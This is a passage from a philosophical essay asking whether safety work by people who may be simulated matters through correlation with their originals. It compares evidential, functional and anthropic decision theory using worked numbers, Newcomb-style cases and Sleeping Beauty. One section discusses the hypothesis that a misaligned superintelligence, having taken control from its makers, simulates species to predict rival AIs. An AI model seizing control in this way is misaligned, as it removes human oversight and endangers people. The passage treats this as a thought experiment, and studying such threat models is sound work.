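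A simulation may also diverge further from reality the longer it runs, as Tomasik notes, because small errors grow. An error that doubled every month would grow about a billionfold in 30 months. Nobody knows the true rate, and it must differ from one thing to another. Weather diverges within weeks, while constitutions can stay the same for generations. Births are especially fragile, since conceiving a child at a slightly different moment usually produces a different child. A simulation that began in 1900 with small errors would therefore probably reach the 2020s without containing any of us. One that began a year ago could contain close versions of everybody, if the simulators had somehow worked out what everybody was like then.

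Tomasik mentions that simulators might run the distant past once, in great detail, and then start many later histories from the same point. Everyone alive at that point would begin as an exact copy of their counterparts in the other branches. But they would be copies of people outside the simulation only if the shared past had followed real history closely, so we could have many simulated copies without having originals.

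The simulators could try to correct the drift. Bostrom's 2003 paper allows for a director who edits the brains of people who notice an anomaly, or who goes back a few seconds and reruns them. The forum contributor suspected that simulators might have to use such revisions to keep a simulation in line with history. If they changed your decision whenever it differed from the recorded one, the match would be perfect, but you would be like a calculator that displays a figure copied from another calculator without doing the sum. Your choice would still be excellent evidence of the original's, though it is doubtful whether you would be deciding anything on the original's behalf.

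Researchers may also depart from history on purpose. Tomasik sees no scientific need to run the same history twice, except perhaps to find faults in the program or check earlier results. According to Greene, researchers who study what might have happened have to vary the conditions at the point where history is supposed to diverge. Those who study AI would presumably vary whatever they think affects it, such as the funding available for safety research or the temperament of a company's founder. They would set that factor without regard to what it was in the original world, much as doctors in a drug trial choose at random who gets the drug. The more the factor influences your choice, the less you can learn from your choice about the original's. A woman who would work on safety whatever the price of computer chips would still match her original if the researchers varied only that price, but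 she might not if they varied how frightening the early AI accidents were.

### A superintelligence that studies its rivals

Most of these difficulties appear in the hypothesis that two LessWrong contributors, Miller and Turchin, set out in *Our Reality*. They call the AI that they think is studying us a "paperclip maximizer", after a thought experiment about an AI that converts everything it can reach into paperclips. The term now means any superintelligence that pursues a goal its makers would not have wanted, and Miller and Turchin think this AI's goal is almost certainly something other than making paperclips.

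A superintelligence of this kind would spread through space and might command the resources of thousands of galaxies. Knowing what its rivals were likely to value and do would help it decide how much of those resources to put into weapons, and perhaps let it avoid wars or agree on trades before meeting them. There are too many possible superintelligences to examine one by one. But evolved species vary much less than the superintelligences they might build, so it could simulate species instead and see what each is likely to build.

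The AI running the simulation would not need to simulate the new superintelligence, which would take a great deal of computing power and could be dangerous. Miller and Turchin therefore predict that our simulation will end or restart once people lose control to a superintelligence or ensure that nobody ever builds one. To save computing power, the AI would probably fake most of the cosmos and human history, and it might simulate many people without consciousness.

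Miller and Turchin argue that this hypothesis would explain several features of our situation. One is that we live just before the arrival of superintelligence, even though, on the ordinary view, most people in history do not. They call this timing "suspiciously convenient" in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to the AI they believe is simulating us. The hypothesis would also explain why no aliens have contacted us, since a species controlled by aliens would not be worth studying. It offers an explanation for human recklessness too. Superintelligences that share their makers' values form a much smaller set than those that don't, so a simulator would need fewer simulations of careful species for an adequate sample, and most simulated people would belong to careless species.

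The authors also list ways they could be wrong. Superintelligences might find each other predictable without any simulations, or be too far apart ever to meet. Simulations that use little computation might be accurate enough without containing anybody conscious, in which case we are not in one. A commenter under *Our Reality* adds that a superintelligence with good values would also want to know about its neighbours, so being studied would be little evidence that a misaligned one is studying us. Another argues that our physics is far too elaborate for a simulation with such a narrow purpose. Simulators could run many more simple worlds than detailed ones, so we should expect to find ourselves in about the simplest world that could contain minds and still pass for real. This objection seems strong against simulations that use the least computation, but less strong against ones that fill in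 the physics only where somebody looks.

If the hypothesis were true, it would support some parts of the second premise and undermine others. The simulating AI needs realistic decisions because it wants to learn what real species do. Miller and Turchin even expect it to spend computing power to keep simulated people as confident as real people that they are not simulated. But it can use invented species to learn how often various kinds of species build various kinds of superintelligences, so it does not need to replicate one particular humanity.

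It may also simulate some histories far more often than others. In 2025, a commenter under *Our Reality* suggested that simulators would use importance sampling, a statistical method that concentrates effort on the cases whose outcomes are hardest to predict. The commenter's example was testing a poker-playing program. To use less computation than simply playing 100 million hands, the tester plays each of 100,000 opening deals 100 times. In most deals the result hardly varies, because the program has a hopeless hand and always folds. The tester then picks the 10,000 deals with the most variable results and plays each another 1,000 times. These uncertain deals make up a tenth of the total but account for 11 million of the 20 million hands played, or 55 percent.

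If simulators treat civilizations in the same way, most simulated people live in histories that could easily go either way. The commenter predicted that important events in such a world would often depend on coincidences with about even odds. Another commenter had joked about this when a bullet narrowly missed Donald Trump. A third took the example more seriously, since whether a president survives might affect how carefully a country develops AI. None of this is much evidence that anyone is sampling our history, because people remember and talk about close calls more than other events.

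If the suggestion is right, simulators would have little to learn from a history in which people made a good outcome nearly certain, and would run it less often. More importantly, the simulated civilizations would mostly resemble the legislature that votes 51 to 49. Even if everyone in them chose almost exactly as a real counterpart did, success in a simulated civilization would be poor evidence of success in the real one. The suggestion affects an individual's effort differently. A commenter who accepted the sampling idea concluded that we are probably copies of people in an influential part of some real world and should act with that world in mind. This is reasonable if each simulated history corresponds to a real one, but Turchin doubts that it does.

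### Worlds with no original

Turchin himself raised the possibility, in a comment, that a simulated person has no counterpart outside the simulation. He concluded that "there is no relevant base reality" in that case, leaving aside theories on which the universe is infinite. The world that matters to a simulated person would then be the simulation and its owners. Turchin thought that even a small chance of escaping the simulation, perhaps by negotiating with the owners, could be worth more than anything we might do for a base reality in which humans probably die out anyway.

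The argument has a more serious problem than poor fidelity if an alien superintelligence made us up, because then no original civilization has a future that depends on what our counterparts decide. Simulators who reconstruct their ancestors badly still had ancestors who made some choice about AI.

One reply is that in a large enough universe, some unsimulated civilization resembles us whether or not the simulators copied it. The strongest version assumes an infinite universe. Tomasik quotes Bostrom's observation that, on our best current physics, an infinite universe would almost certainly contain every possible human brain state somewhere. An unsimulated person with exactly your brain state would then exist, and would make your choice as long as her inputs matched yours. Turchin concedes this in the proviso about infinite universes. But such a universe would also contain infinitely many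 simulated versions of you, and infinitely many brains that formed by chance and will fall apart in a moment. *Our Reality* lists this among the reasons its thesis might be false, because with infinitely many observers in every category, it is unclear what it means to say that we are probably in one of them. For the same reason, it is unclear how much an infinitely distant twin should count.

A more modest form of the reply assumes only that the universe contains many civilizations. An AI that simulates species to predict its rivals gains nothing from simulating species unlike any that exist, so if it does its job well, its simulated civilizations will resemble real ones in the respects that determine what they do about AI. Our choice could then be weakly correlated with the choices of many real civilizations, although none of them is our original. In principle, weak correlations could add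 up. If a thousand civilizations were each a tenth of a percentage point more likely to make some safety effort because we did, the expected number of extra efforts would be one, the same as from a single civilization whose choice matched ours perfectly. But nobody has a way to measure a correlation that small, or to show that it isn't zero. Two species may both race to build AI because competition pushes them to, and that similarity would remain whatever you or I decided.

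Tomasik considers two further ways in which simulated and unsimulated people might fail to correspond. We might have copies only in simulations, for example because our simulators invented laws of physics that no unsimulated world has, or because they have worked miracles in our history. There would then be no unsimulated original through which safety work could have value. Tomasik, who was comparing near-term help with work on the far future, concludes that this possibility favours near-term help, because many simulated copies would give it and hardly any could influence a long future.

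Alternatively, our copies might all be outside simulations, because faithful simulation is too hard. Human decisions could depend on quantum effects in the brain that require too much computation to simulate. Simulators could avoid this problem by growing real brains and connecting them to a virtual world, although a body that lies still all day affects its brain differently from an active one. They could also make an entire planet look like Earth and fake the signals from space, but Tomasik doubts that many civilizations would use a whole planet for each simulation.

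If neither method is practical, there might still be simulated people who believe they live on the original Earth but whose minds work differently from any unsimulated person's. Tomasik suspects they could be unable to tell the difference by introspection. A woman who knew all this would not know which kind of mind she had. Her safety effort can affect the far future directly if she is unsimulated, but if she is simulated, nobody outside the simulation decides as she does, so her effort has no value through correlation.

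## Evidential decision theory: our choice as evidence about the original's

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you can have a reason to act for the sake of a world you cannot affect, as long as your act would be good news about it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the usual formula for the value of an act A:

EV(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

The sum is over every possible outcome O, where V(O) is the value of O and P(O | A) is the probability of O given that you do A.

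Recall the test case, in which you are certainly simulated and only the original's effort, worth 5,000 units, achieves anything. Suppose you care fully about the original's future, and the original makes the effort with a probability of 0.9 if you do and 0.4 if you do not. Then

EV(effort) = 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 4,500

EV(no effort) = 0.4 × 5,000 + 0.6 × 0 = 2,000

Your effort is good news worth 2,500 units. If it costs you 100 units' worth of time and money, you should make it.

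Probabilities like these could arise if there is an even chance that the simulators reproduced your reasoning faithfully, in which case the original does whatever you do. Otherwise, the original decides independently and makes the effort with a probability of 0.8. The original's probability of making the effort is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if you make it, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if you don't. The 0.8 adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect the difference. As long as your choice isn't evidence about how faithful the simulators were, the value of your effort is the chance of a faithful copy multiplied by 5,000.

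The value of your effort therefore falls smoothly as the correlation weakens. At a 10 percent chance of a faithful copy, your effort is worth 500 units, and at 1 percent it is worth 50. Any correlation gives the effort some value, but if making it means giving up 100 units, it stops being worthwhile when the chance drops below 2 percent.

### Managing the news

David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, objected that evidential decision theory amounts to managing the news. The original either makes the effort or does not, and if the simulators are its descendants, it decided long ago. A woman who spends her evenings on safety work in a doomed simulation becomes more hopeful about the original world but does nothing to improve it, and she gives up time she could have spent with her children.

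Carlsmith, who thinks you should cooperate with an exact copy, replies that it is surprisingly hard to manage the news about things you can't influence. Suppose you are 70 percent confident that your candidate lost yesterday's election. Refusing to open the newspaper, or writing a victory headline across the front page, would give you no evidence about the votes. If you are rational, you will still be 70 percent confident of the loss, so EDT gives you no reason to do either. Safety effort in a simulation is different only if learning of it should change a clear-headed person's view of the original.

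Whether your safety work should count as evidence that your original does it too depends partly on why you do it. Carlsmith imagines someone on an isolated island who votes because her vote is evidence that other people vote. Hardly anyone else votes for that reason, so her vote is mainly evidence about whether decision theorists vote. Similarly, if a simulated woman takes up safety work only because it would be good news about her original, her choice is weak evidence about an original who expects to affect the future directly and so doesn't need that reason. Her work is better evidence if she acts from motives they share, such as fear of an AI disaster. The argument from correlated choices therefore works best for people who would have done safety work without it, which limits how much new effort it can justify. This limit doesn't apply if the original also suspects that she is simulated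 and weighs the same argument.

None of this applies to an exact copy that receives exactly the same inputs, and Carlsmith uses this case to argue against causal decision theory. If you want a message to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you can write it on your own. Suppose you start out 99 percent confident that your copy will defect in the dilemma with the million-dollar payoffs. A causal decision theorist in your position would value cooperating at $10,000, a 1 percent chance of a million. They would then compare cooperating with defecting using a figure they know is wrong, since anyone who cooperates with an exact copy gets the full million.

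Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, devised a bet on the past that also helps with Lewis's complaint. In the version Kment discusses, you are certain that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together determine everything you do today. You can raise your arm or keep it down.

| | Yesterday determined that you keep it down | Yesterday determined that you raise it |
|---|---|---|
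| **You raise your arm** | you win $10 | you lose $1 |
| **You keep it down** | you win $1 | you lose $10 |

Raising your arm pays $9 more in either column, and you cannot affect yesterday, so standard causal decision theory says you should raise it. But everyone who raises an arm loses $1, and everyone who keeps it down wins $1. Ahmed and Kment think the only rational choice is to keep it down. If they are right, a past fact that you cannot influence can still matter to your choice. The original's decision may be a fact of this kind.

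Kment's theory combines evidential and causal reasoning rather than accepting EDT in general. It says you should reason evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your act, reason causally on the assumption that they don't, and take a weighted average of the results. People who know they are simulated have an unusual reason to give the evidential result more weight, because a computer program normally does the same thing every time it starts from the same state with the same inputs.

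### Whether your motives already carry the evidence

Suppose the simulators copied only your temperament. Half of all people are cautious and make the effort with probability 0.9, and the other half are careless and make it with probability 0.1. If you don't know which you are, making the effort raises the probability that you are cautious, and therefore that your original is too, from 0.5 to 0.9. The original's probability of making the effort is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If you don't make the effort, it is 0.18. The difference of 0.64 makes your effort worth 3,200 units.

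But most people have some idea of their own temperament. If you already know that you are cautious, you know that your original is too, and that it will make the effort with probability 0.9 whatever you do. Your effort is then worth nothing, because it adds no evidence about the original's choice.

Supporters of EDT first used this reasoning to defend it in cases like the smoking lesion. Ahmed thinks that a realistic lesion would make people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. A woman who notices this desire (the "tickle") already has the bad evidence about her arteries, and smoking gives her no more of it, so under EDT she may as well smoke. This "tickle defence" saves EDT from the embarrassing verdict that she should not smoke, but it also threatens the value of safety effort in a simulation.

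*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) traces a more general version to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Eells assumed that whatever links a rational person's act to a state of the world must work through her beliefs and desires. On this assumption, once she knows her beliefs and desires, the act gives her no further evidence about that state. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, added that the relevant beliefs and desires are those she has at the end of her deliberation.

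Huttegger models such a deliberation in Newcomb's problem. At first the woman thinks that taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. That makes one box look better, so she becomes more confident that she will take one, and therefore more confident that the million is there. In an earlier model by Brian Skyrms, deliberation could stop once the two acts looked equally good. In Huttegger's model, the woman goes on examining her own attitudes, and as she learns more about them, her act gives her less and less extra evidence. She may lean towards one box at first, but she eventually becomes certain that she will take both.

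An evidential decision theorist switches to taking both boxes only when very little of the correlation is left. She prefers one box as long as taking it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. In the test case, with a cost of 100 units, self-knowledge would have to shrink the difference in probability from 0.5 to below 0.02 before you gave up the effort.

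Few people know themselves that well. Huttegger's result requires the chooser to believe that only her beliefs, her desires and her rule for choosing determine what she does. It can fail if she thinks hidden factors influence her, or that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. Lewis similarly argued against Eells that decision theory should also guide people who can't quite tell how strong their own desires are.

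A simulated person is very likely to be in this position. Simulators who reproduced her brain in detail would reproduce influences she has never noticed, such as how tired she gets in the afternoon or how readily she defers to a confident friend. Her choice is evidence about these influences, which the original shares. The tickle defence is much more damaging when the likeness consists of a few obvious traits, like being cautious, because she knows about those before she decides.

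With an exact copy, the tickle defence has another problem. If you knew your motives so completely that you were certain you would make the effort, the probability of not making it would be zero, and EDT's formula would give no value for not making it. Carlsmith adds that a version of EDT in which the tickle defence always worked would lead you to defect against your copy. Anyone who adopted EDT in order to cooperate would then have little reason to keep it.

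### When you already know how things turned out

EDT's most serious problem arises when the simulators are the original humanity's own descendants, which is the case Bostrom's argument is mainly about. If those descendants exist, the original humanity survived.

To see what follows, suppose the original's survival is worth 25,000 units and its safety effort raises the chance of survival from 50 to 70 percent. The effort is then worth 0.2 × 25,000, which is the 5,000 units of the test case. Before you know anything about your simulators, you can calculate the chance that the original survives:

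- If you make the effort, it is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68.
- If you do not, it is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58.

The difference is 0.1, and 0.1 × 25,000 gives the familiar 2,500 units.

Now you learn that the simulators are the original's descendants. The chance that the original survived is then 1 whether or not you make the effort, so you expect 25,000 units either way. Your effort adds no expected value, however good the copy and however much you care. Your choice is still evidence about whether the original made the effort, with a probability of 92.6 percent if you do and 48.3 percent if you don't, but you already know that the original survived.

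But a future's value depends on more than survival. A surviving humanity might have handed all power to a small group, or spread across the galaxy with values it would once have found repugnant. Suppose a good future is worth 15,000 units more than a poor one, and the original's effort raised the chance of a good one from 60 to 70 percent. If you don't know which kind of future your simulators live in, your effort is still worth about 0.44 × 1,500, or 660 units. So in this example, learning that the original survived removes most, but not all, of the value of your effort.

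If the simulators are aliens, you learn much less about the outcome. They might be simulating humanity because they expect to meet it and want to know what it will become. Your effort can then keep its full value of 2,500 units. However, the correlation is likely to be weaker than 0.5, because aliens would have poorer records of us and might have invented us.

If the original humanity built a misaligned AI and lost control to it, the original's future is already lost, so your effort is worth nothing. If another species built the AI, as *Our Reality* hypothesizes, the AI's existence doesn't settle whether the original humanity succeeded, so your effort can still be good news.

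In practice you would probably not know who the simulators were, and that uncertainty can make your effort valuable. Suppose they come from the original Earth and are either humanity's descendants or a misaligned AI that displaced humanity, and that either would run the same number of simulations. Your effort would be worth nothing if you knew which they were, but it is worth the full 2,500 units if you don't, because it raises the probability that they are descendants from 0.58 to 0.68. If the AI would run only a tenth as many simulations as the descendants, you would already be fairly sure that the simulators were descendants, and your effort would be worth about 560 units.

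Many people will find this hard to accept. If you would stop your safety effort whatever you learned about the simulators, it seems pointless to make that effort now. Kment describes the same argument in Newcomb's problem, where you know you would take both boxes if you could see inside them, so it seems you should defer to your better-informed self. An evidential decision theorist who takes one box has already rejected that argument and can consistently reject it here. But her safety effort would then end once she learned who the simulators were. An updateless chooser would carry on, because she follows the policy that looked best before she found out.

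### The choice as evidence that we are simulated

What civilizations do about AI affects who survives to run simulations, and so how many simulated people there are. Our choice can therefore be evidence about whether we are simulated.

*Is Our Universe A Newcomb's Paradox Simulation?* (Arel, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares our position to Newcomb's problem. Arel argued that if we work for the long-term future, other people like us probably do so too. Their civilizations survive and create countless simulations of times like ours, so we are almost certainly in one. If we live for pleasure instead, people like us presumably do the same, their civilizations die out, and nobody runs the simulations. We are then probably real, and have given up a real future. Arel called these "half-baked midnight thoughts" and asked readers for help with the decision theory.

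Suppose, for example, that all civilizations at our stage choose as we do, and that safety effort raises the share that survive from 30 to 60 percent. Each survivor runs ten simulations of its past, and the other civilizations run none. If we make the effort, there are on average six simulated histories for each original one, so the chance that we are simulated is 6/7, or 86 percent. If we don't, there are three, and the chance is 75 percent.

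Tristan Cook replied to Arel the same day, saying that simulations might exist whatever we choose. A misaligned AI from Earth would still have reasons to simulate the twenty-first century, and aliens might want to learn about other civilizations. In the example, if the AI that replaces a failed civilization also runs ten simulations, the chance that we are simulated is 10/11 whether or not we make the effort, so our choice is no evidence about whether we are simulated. If it runs twenty, the chance is about 93 percent with the effort and 94 percent without it, so safety effort is very slight evidence that we are real.

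Cook also denied that the situation is like Newcomb's problem. If humanity survives only when people work for the long term, and only a surviving humanity runs simulations, nobody can both live for pleasure and be simulated. A person who decides to live for pleasure because she thinks she is probably simulated would show that she isn't. Cook thought that causal and evidential decision theorists would agree about what to do, but added that this assumes you think of yourself as choosing a policy. The assumption matters because a causal decision theorist who considers only her own act treats the chance that she is simulated as fixed while she decides.

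Evidential decision theory can give less support to safety work than causal decision theory does. Suppose an evidential decision theorist cares only about the future of her own world, and simulated worlds end early, so she gets what she wants only if her world is original and survives. In the example with no AI simulators, the probability of this is 1/7 × 0.6, or 8.6 percent, if she makes the effort, and 1/4 × 0.3, or 7.5 percent, if she does not. The effort doubles a civilization's chance of survival but raises her chance of getting what she wants by only about one percentage point, because it is also evidence that her world is a simulation. With a thousand simulations per survivor, the gain nearly vanishes. A causal decision theorist with the same concerns, who puts a fixed chance of 20 percent on being original, would gain 0.2 × 0.3, or six percentage points.

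The trouble comes from caring only about one's own world. If she refuses to make the effort, she is more likely to be original, but only because fewer civilizations survive to simulate anyone, and no original civilization is better off. If she cares about every original civilization in the example, making the effort is evidence that 60 percent of them survive instead of 30 percent, whether her own world is original or simulated.

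You may have some of the evidence before you choose anything. *Our Reality* argues that, if the arrival of superintelligence is as important as it seems, it is odd that you are one of the few people with a strong interest in it. In a simulation designed to study that event, a large share of the conscious people might have such an interest. If this is right, caring about AI safety is evidence that you are simulated. But you already know that you care, so by the tickle defence, acting on your concern adds little further evidence.

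### Counting copies twice

We have so far treated the number of copies informally. When different theories imply different numbers of copies, EDT can go wrong by counting them twice. The standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem (Armstrong 2017, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*). Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget the first awakening. The problem is to decide what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

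Under the self-sampling assumption, she still gives heads a probability of one half. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers. Two of the three possible awakenings follow tails, so she gives heads a probability of one third.

Now suppose that, each time she wakes, somebody offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she always accepts, she wins $2 in half of all experiments and loses $3 in the other half, an average loss of 50 cents. She should decline. What she does depends on both her probabilities and her decision theory:

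- With the self-sampling assumption and EDT, she expects ½ × $2 − ½ × $3, a loss of 50 cents, and declines. Her acceptance is evidence that she also accepts on the other day, so a win on tails counts as $2.
- With the self-indication assumption and causal decision theory, she expects ⅔ × $1 − ⅓ × $3, a loss of 33 cents, and also declines.
- With the self-indication assumption and EDT, she expects ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3, a gain of 33 cents, and accepts.

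In the last case, the second awakening counts once when she sets her probabilities and again when she adds up her winnings. Armstrong notes that the first two combinations generally lead to the same decisions, so it is hard to tell from a person's choices what probabilities she is using.

Simulations make the mistake far larger. Compare a theory in which you have no copies with one in which a thousand beings choose exactly as you do, each with the same effect on its own world. The thousand effects should count a thousand times as much as one, but combining the self-indication assumption with EDT makes them count a million times as much.

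An evidential decision theorist can avoid the mistake by using the self-sampling assumption. But Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant of the problem in which she accepts a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, whichever of the two assumptions she uses. Philosophers have also used betting arguments to support the self-indication assumption. Armstrong objects that these arguments, including one by Briggs, rely on an unstated assumption about how much each copy values the others. Armstrong's own approach assigns no probability to which copy you are. Beauty uses the coin's ordinary odds and asks which choice would be best for all her awakened selves to make, given how much they care about one another.

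## Functional decision theory: one decision carried out in many places

Sleeping Beauty makes the same choice each time she wakes because she goes through the same reasoning each time. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should ask which choice that reasoning should produce, given the results everywhere someone goes through it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use their two calculators, both working out the same sum, to explain when one thing depends on another. Suppose one is in Paris, the other is in Tokyo, and both happen to be pink. If the sum came out differently in Paris, it would also come out differently in Tokyo. But if the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two displays "subjunctively depend" on a shared function, whereas the colours merely match. They treat causation as a special case of this dependence.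 For example, if the Paris display had been different, a scribe copying it down would have written a different number.

The value of an act A under FDT is then

EV(A) = Σ P(O | do(my procedure outputs A)) × V(O)

The sum is again over every possible outcome O. The operator "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting one thing by hand, recalculating whatever depends on it, and leaving everything else alone. A causal decision theorist sets her own act, so only the effects of that act change. A functional decision theorist sets the output of her procedure, which changes every act the procedure produces and the effects of those acts.

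### Shared procedure or common cause

Take the test case, in which you are certainly simulated and only the original's effort achieves anything. You begin by supposing that your procedure outputs "make the effort". Your own act changes to match, which costs you some time and money. If the original runs the same procedure, its act changes too, and its world gains 5,000 units. You then suppose that the procedure outputs "don't", work out the results in the same way, and compare. Your effort is worth the full 5,000 units, less its cost to you. (This assumes that the procedure gives the original the same answer, although the original never learned that it was being simulated.)

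Now suppose the simulators copied only the original's cautious temperament. The temperament makes both of you likely to work on safety, much as the lesion makes people both smoke and fall ill. When you imagine your procedure giving a different output, the original still has the same temperament and the same 0.9 probability of making the effort, so your effort is worth nothing.

The table compares the value of your effort under evidential decision theory (EDT) and FDT, before costs.

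| How the original's choice is linked to yours | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| The original runs your procedure | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| You share only a temperament, and don't know which | 3,200 | 0 |
| You share only a temperament, and know which | 0 | 0 |
| The simulators overwrite your decision to match the original's | 5,000 | 0 |

In the last row, your act is like the scribe's note. If you had reached a different decision, the simulators would have corrected it, and nothing in the original's world would have changed.

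In practice you would not know which row you were in. Suppose you see a 20 percent chance that the original runs your procedure, a 30 percent chance that you share only a temperament, and a 50 percent chance that you have nothing relevant in common. Under FDT, your effort is worth 0.2 × 5,000, or 1,000 units. Under EDT, if you don't know your own temperament, it is worth another 0.3 × 3,200, or 1,960 units in all. Once you discover that you are cautious, the extra 960 units disappear and the two theories agree. (All this assumes that your choice is not itself evidence about which row you are in.)

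Under EDT, then, any correlation you have not already accounted for gives your effort some value, while under FDT that value depends on the probability that you and the original share a procedure. FDT still allows for accidents, just as a cosmic ray may make one of two good calculators show the wrong sum. If chance events in the brain made the original do the opposite of its procedure's output one time in ten, your effort would raise the original's probability of acting from 0.1 to 0.9 and be worth 4,000 units.

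### Timeless, updateless and anthropic decision theory

FDT grew out of two earlier theories. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a person chooses as if she were determining the result of an abstract computation. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, added that she should choose a policy, a rule for what to do given each thing she might observe, and judge it by the probabilities she had before she observed anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer choosing policies, but they mostly discuss single acts because the difference doesn't affect their examples. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought FDT and subjunctive dependence into an academic philosophy journal.

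The decision theorist Abram Demski describes FDT as an umbrella term for this family of theories, left vague partly on purpose, and considers updateless decision theory the clearer example. Demski was replying to the philosopher William MacAskill, whose *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) is one of the main attacks on FDT.

Anthropic decision theory doesn't use probabilities about which copy you are. Armstrong calls it the version of updateless and functional decision theory for problems about copies. It extends to people who are not identical through what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how your decision relates to other people's that come true if everyone involved holds them. For example, if a simulated woman and her original both believed they would choose alike, and each therefore chose what was best for both, they would choose alike. Armstrong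 presents this as a way to secure certain gains and doesn't claim it is the one correct theory of rationality.

Armstrong also points out that identical people can want different things. Two nationalists may both say "my country right or wrong" and support opposite sides in a war. A simulated mother and her original may both want "my children" to be safe, but mean different children. Even if they ran exactly the same procedure, the simulated mother would still have no reason to care what happens to the original's family. FDT supports the premise that correlation can count, but not the premise that we care about the original's future.

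### When you can see how things turned out

Under EDT, your effort loses most or all of its value once you learn that your simulators are descendants of the original humanity, because the original evidently survived. Supporters of updateless choice reply to problems of this kind with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A woman sees $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B. The predictor put the $1,000,000 there only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

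Causal and evidential decision theorists both take both boxes, since they can see the million. A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000. She chooses what her decision procedure outputs on seeing two full boxes, without holding the boxes' contents fixed. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and she takes both boxes whenever box B is empty. A policy of leaving box A when both are full has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. A policy of taking both has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

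Yudkowsky and Soares add that a causal or evidential decision theorist warned in advance would bind herself to leave the $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to Derek Parfit's problem in which a driver finds you dying in the desert. The driver can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy and will take you to the city only if you will pay $1,000 once you get there. If you would see no point in paying after the rescue, you cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave you behind. The two problems have the same structure, but many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes.

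Simulators who descend from the original humanity are like the full box. Suppose a woman concludes from Bostrom's argument that such descendants are simulating her. She infers that the original humanity survived and considers giving up her safety work. But her original may have found the same argument equally convincing while humanity's future was still undecided. If their shared procedure outputs "stop" for people whom the argument has convinced, her original stops too. On the earlier figures, this lowers the original humanity's chance of survival from 70 to 50 percent and loses 5,000 units, so she should continue her work.

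This reply works less well if the news reaches only simulated people. Suppose the simulators write across the sky who they are, and the original never saw such a message. Under the policy "work on safety unless you see the message", the original's chance of survival stays at 70 percent, and nobody who sees the message has to do the work. An updateless chooser who sees it can therefore stop working on safety, unless her original's choice somehow depends on what she would do after seeing it.

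Demski's exchange with MacAskill supports this reading. MacAskill objected that a woman who judged everything by her earlier beliefs would keep ordering avocado sandwiches after discovering that she preferred hummus. Demski replied that the policy that looks best in advance is to order whichever she turns out to like. Updateless choosers ignore information only when responding to it would have made things worse overall, as with the transparent boxes.

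FDT's verdict is much harder to accept in MacAskill's main counterexample, called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated you to find out which box you would take. The predictor left a note explaining that you were predicted to take the right box, so the bomb was put in the left one. You will never meet anybody again. Under FDT, you take the left box and burn, because people whose procedure outputs "left" almost always find no bomb there and save $100. MacAskill thinks that any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a person who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one.

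Demski answers that a decision problem should specify how people come to be in it. Someone disposed to take the left box faces a bomb only through an extraordinarily rare error, and her policy does best across all the ways things could have gone. Another commenter asks what the simulated person saw. If the predictor's simulation showed no bomb, what you do on seeing one is a separate decision, and an updateless chooser also takes the right box. The same distinction separates the woman Bostrom's argument convinced from the woman who saw the message in the sky.

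Continuing safety work for an original that has almost certainly survived is a far smaller sacrifice than burning to death, but it is the same kind of sacrifice, so people who accept Guaranteed Payoffs will probably reject it. They could still hold that a shared procedure matters as long as the outcome is unknown, which is all the basic test case requires.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a case even closer to ours. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. Under FDT he should therefore have children, which Schwarz finds absurd.

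People whose simulators are the original's descendants are in much the same position, since they exist only because the original survived. Suppose a simulated woman cares only about her own life, which is worth 1,000 units to her, and making an effort on safety reduces that value by 100. Suppose too that humanity would certainly simulate her if it survived, and that nobody else would. If the shared procedure outputs "make the effort", she has a 70 percent chance of existing with a life worth 900, for an expected value of 630. If it outputs "don't", she has a 50 percent chance of existing with a life worth 1,000, for an expected value of 500. Under FDT, she could therefore have a reason to work on safety even though she is completely selfish. Anyone who agrees with Schwarz about the miserable father will think this reason worthless, because she already exists.

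A 2026 LessWrong post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, suggests that such recommendations would seem less absurd if we stopped treating them as decision theory. On this view, they come from a separate consideration, something like cooperating with your past self. That naturally describes someone who pays the driver after promising to, but it fits less well for a simulated woman who never promised anything and whose past self was also in the simulation.

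### Many instances of one mind

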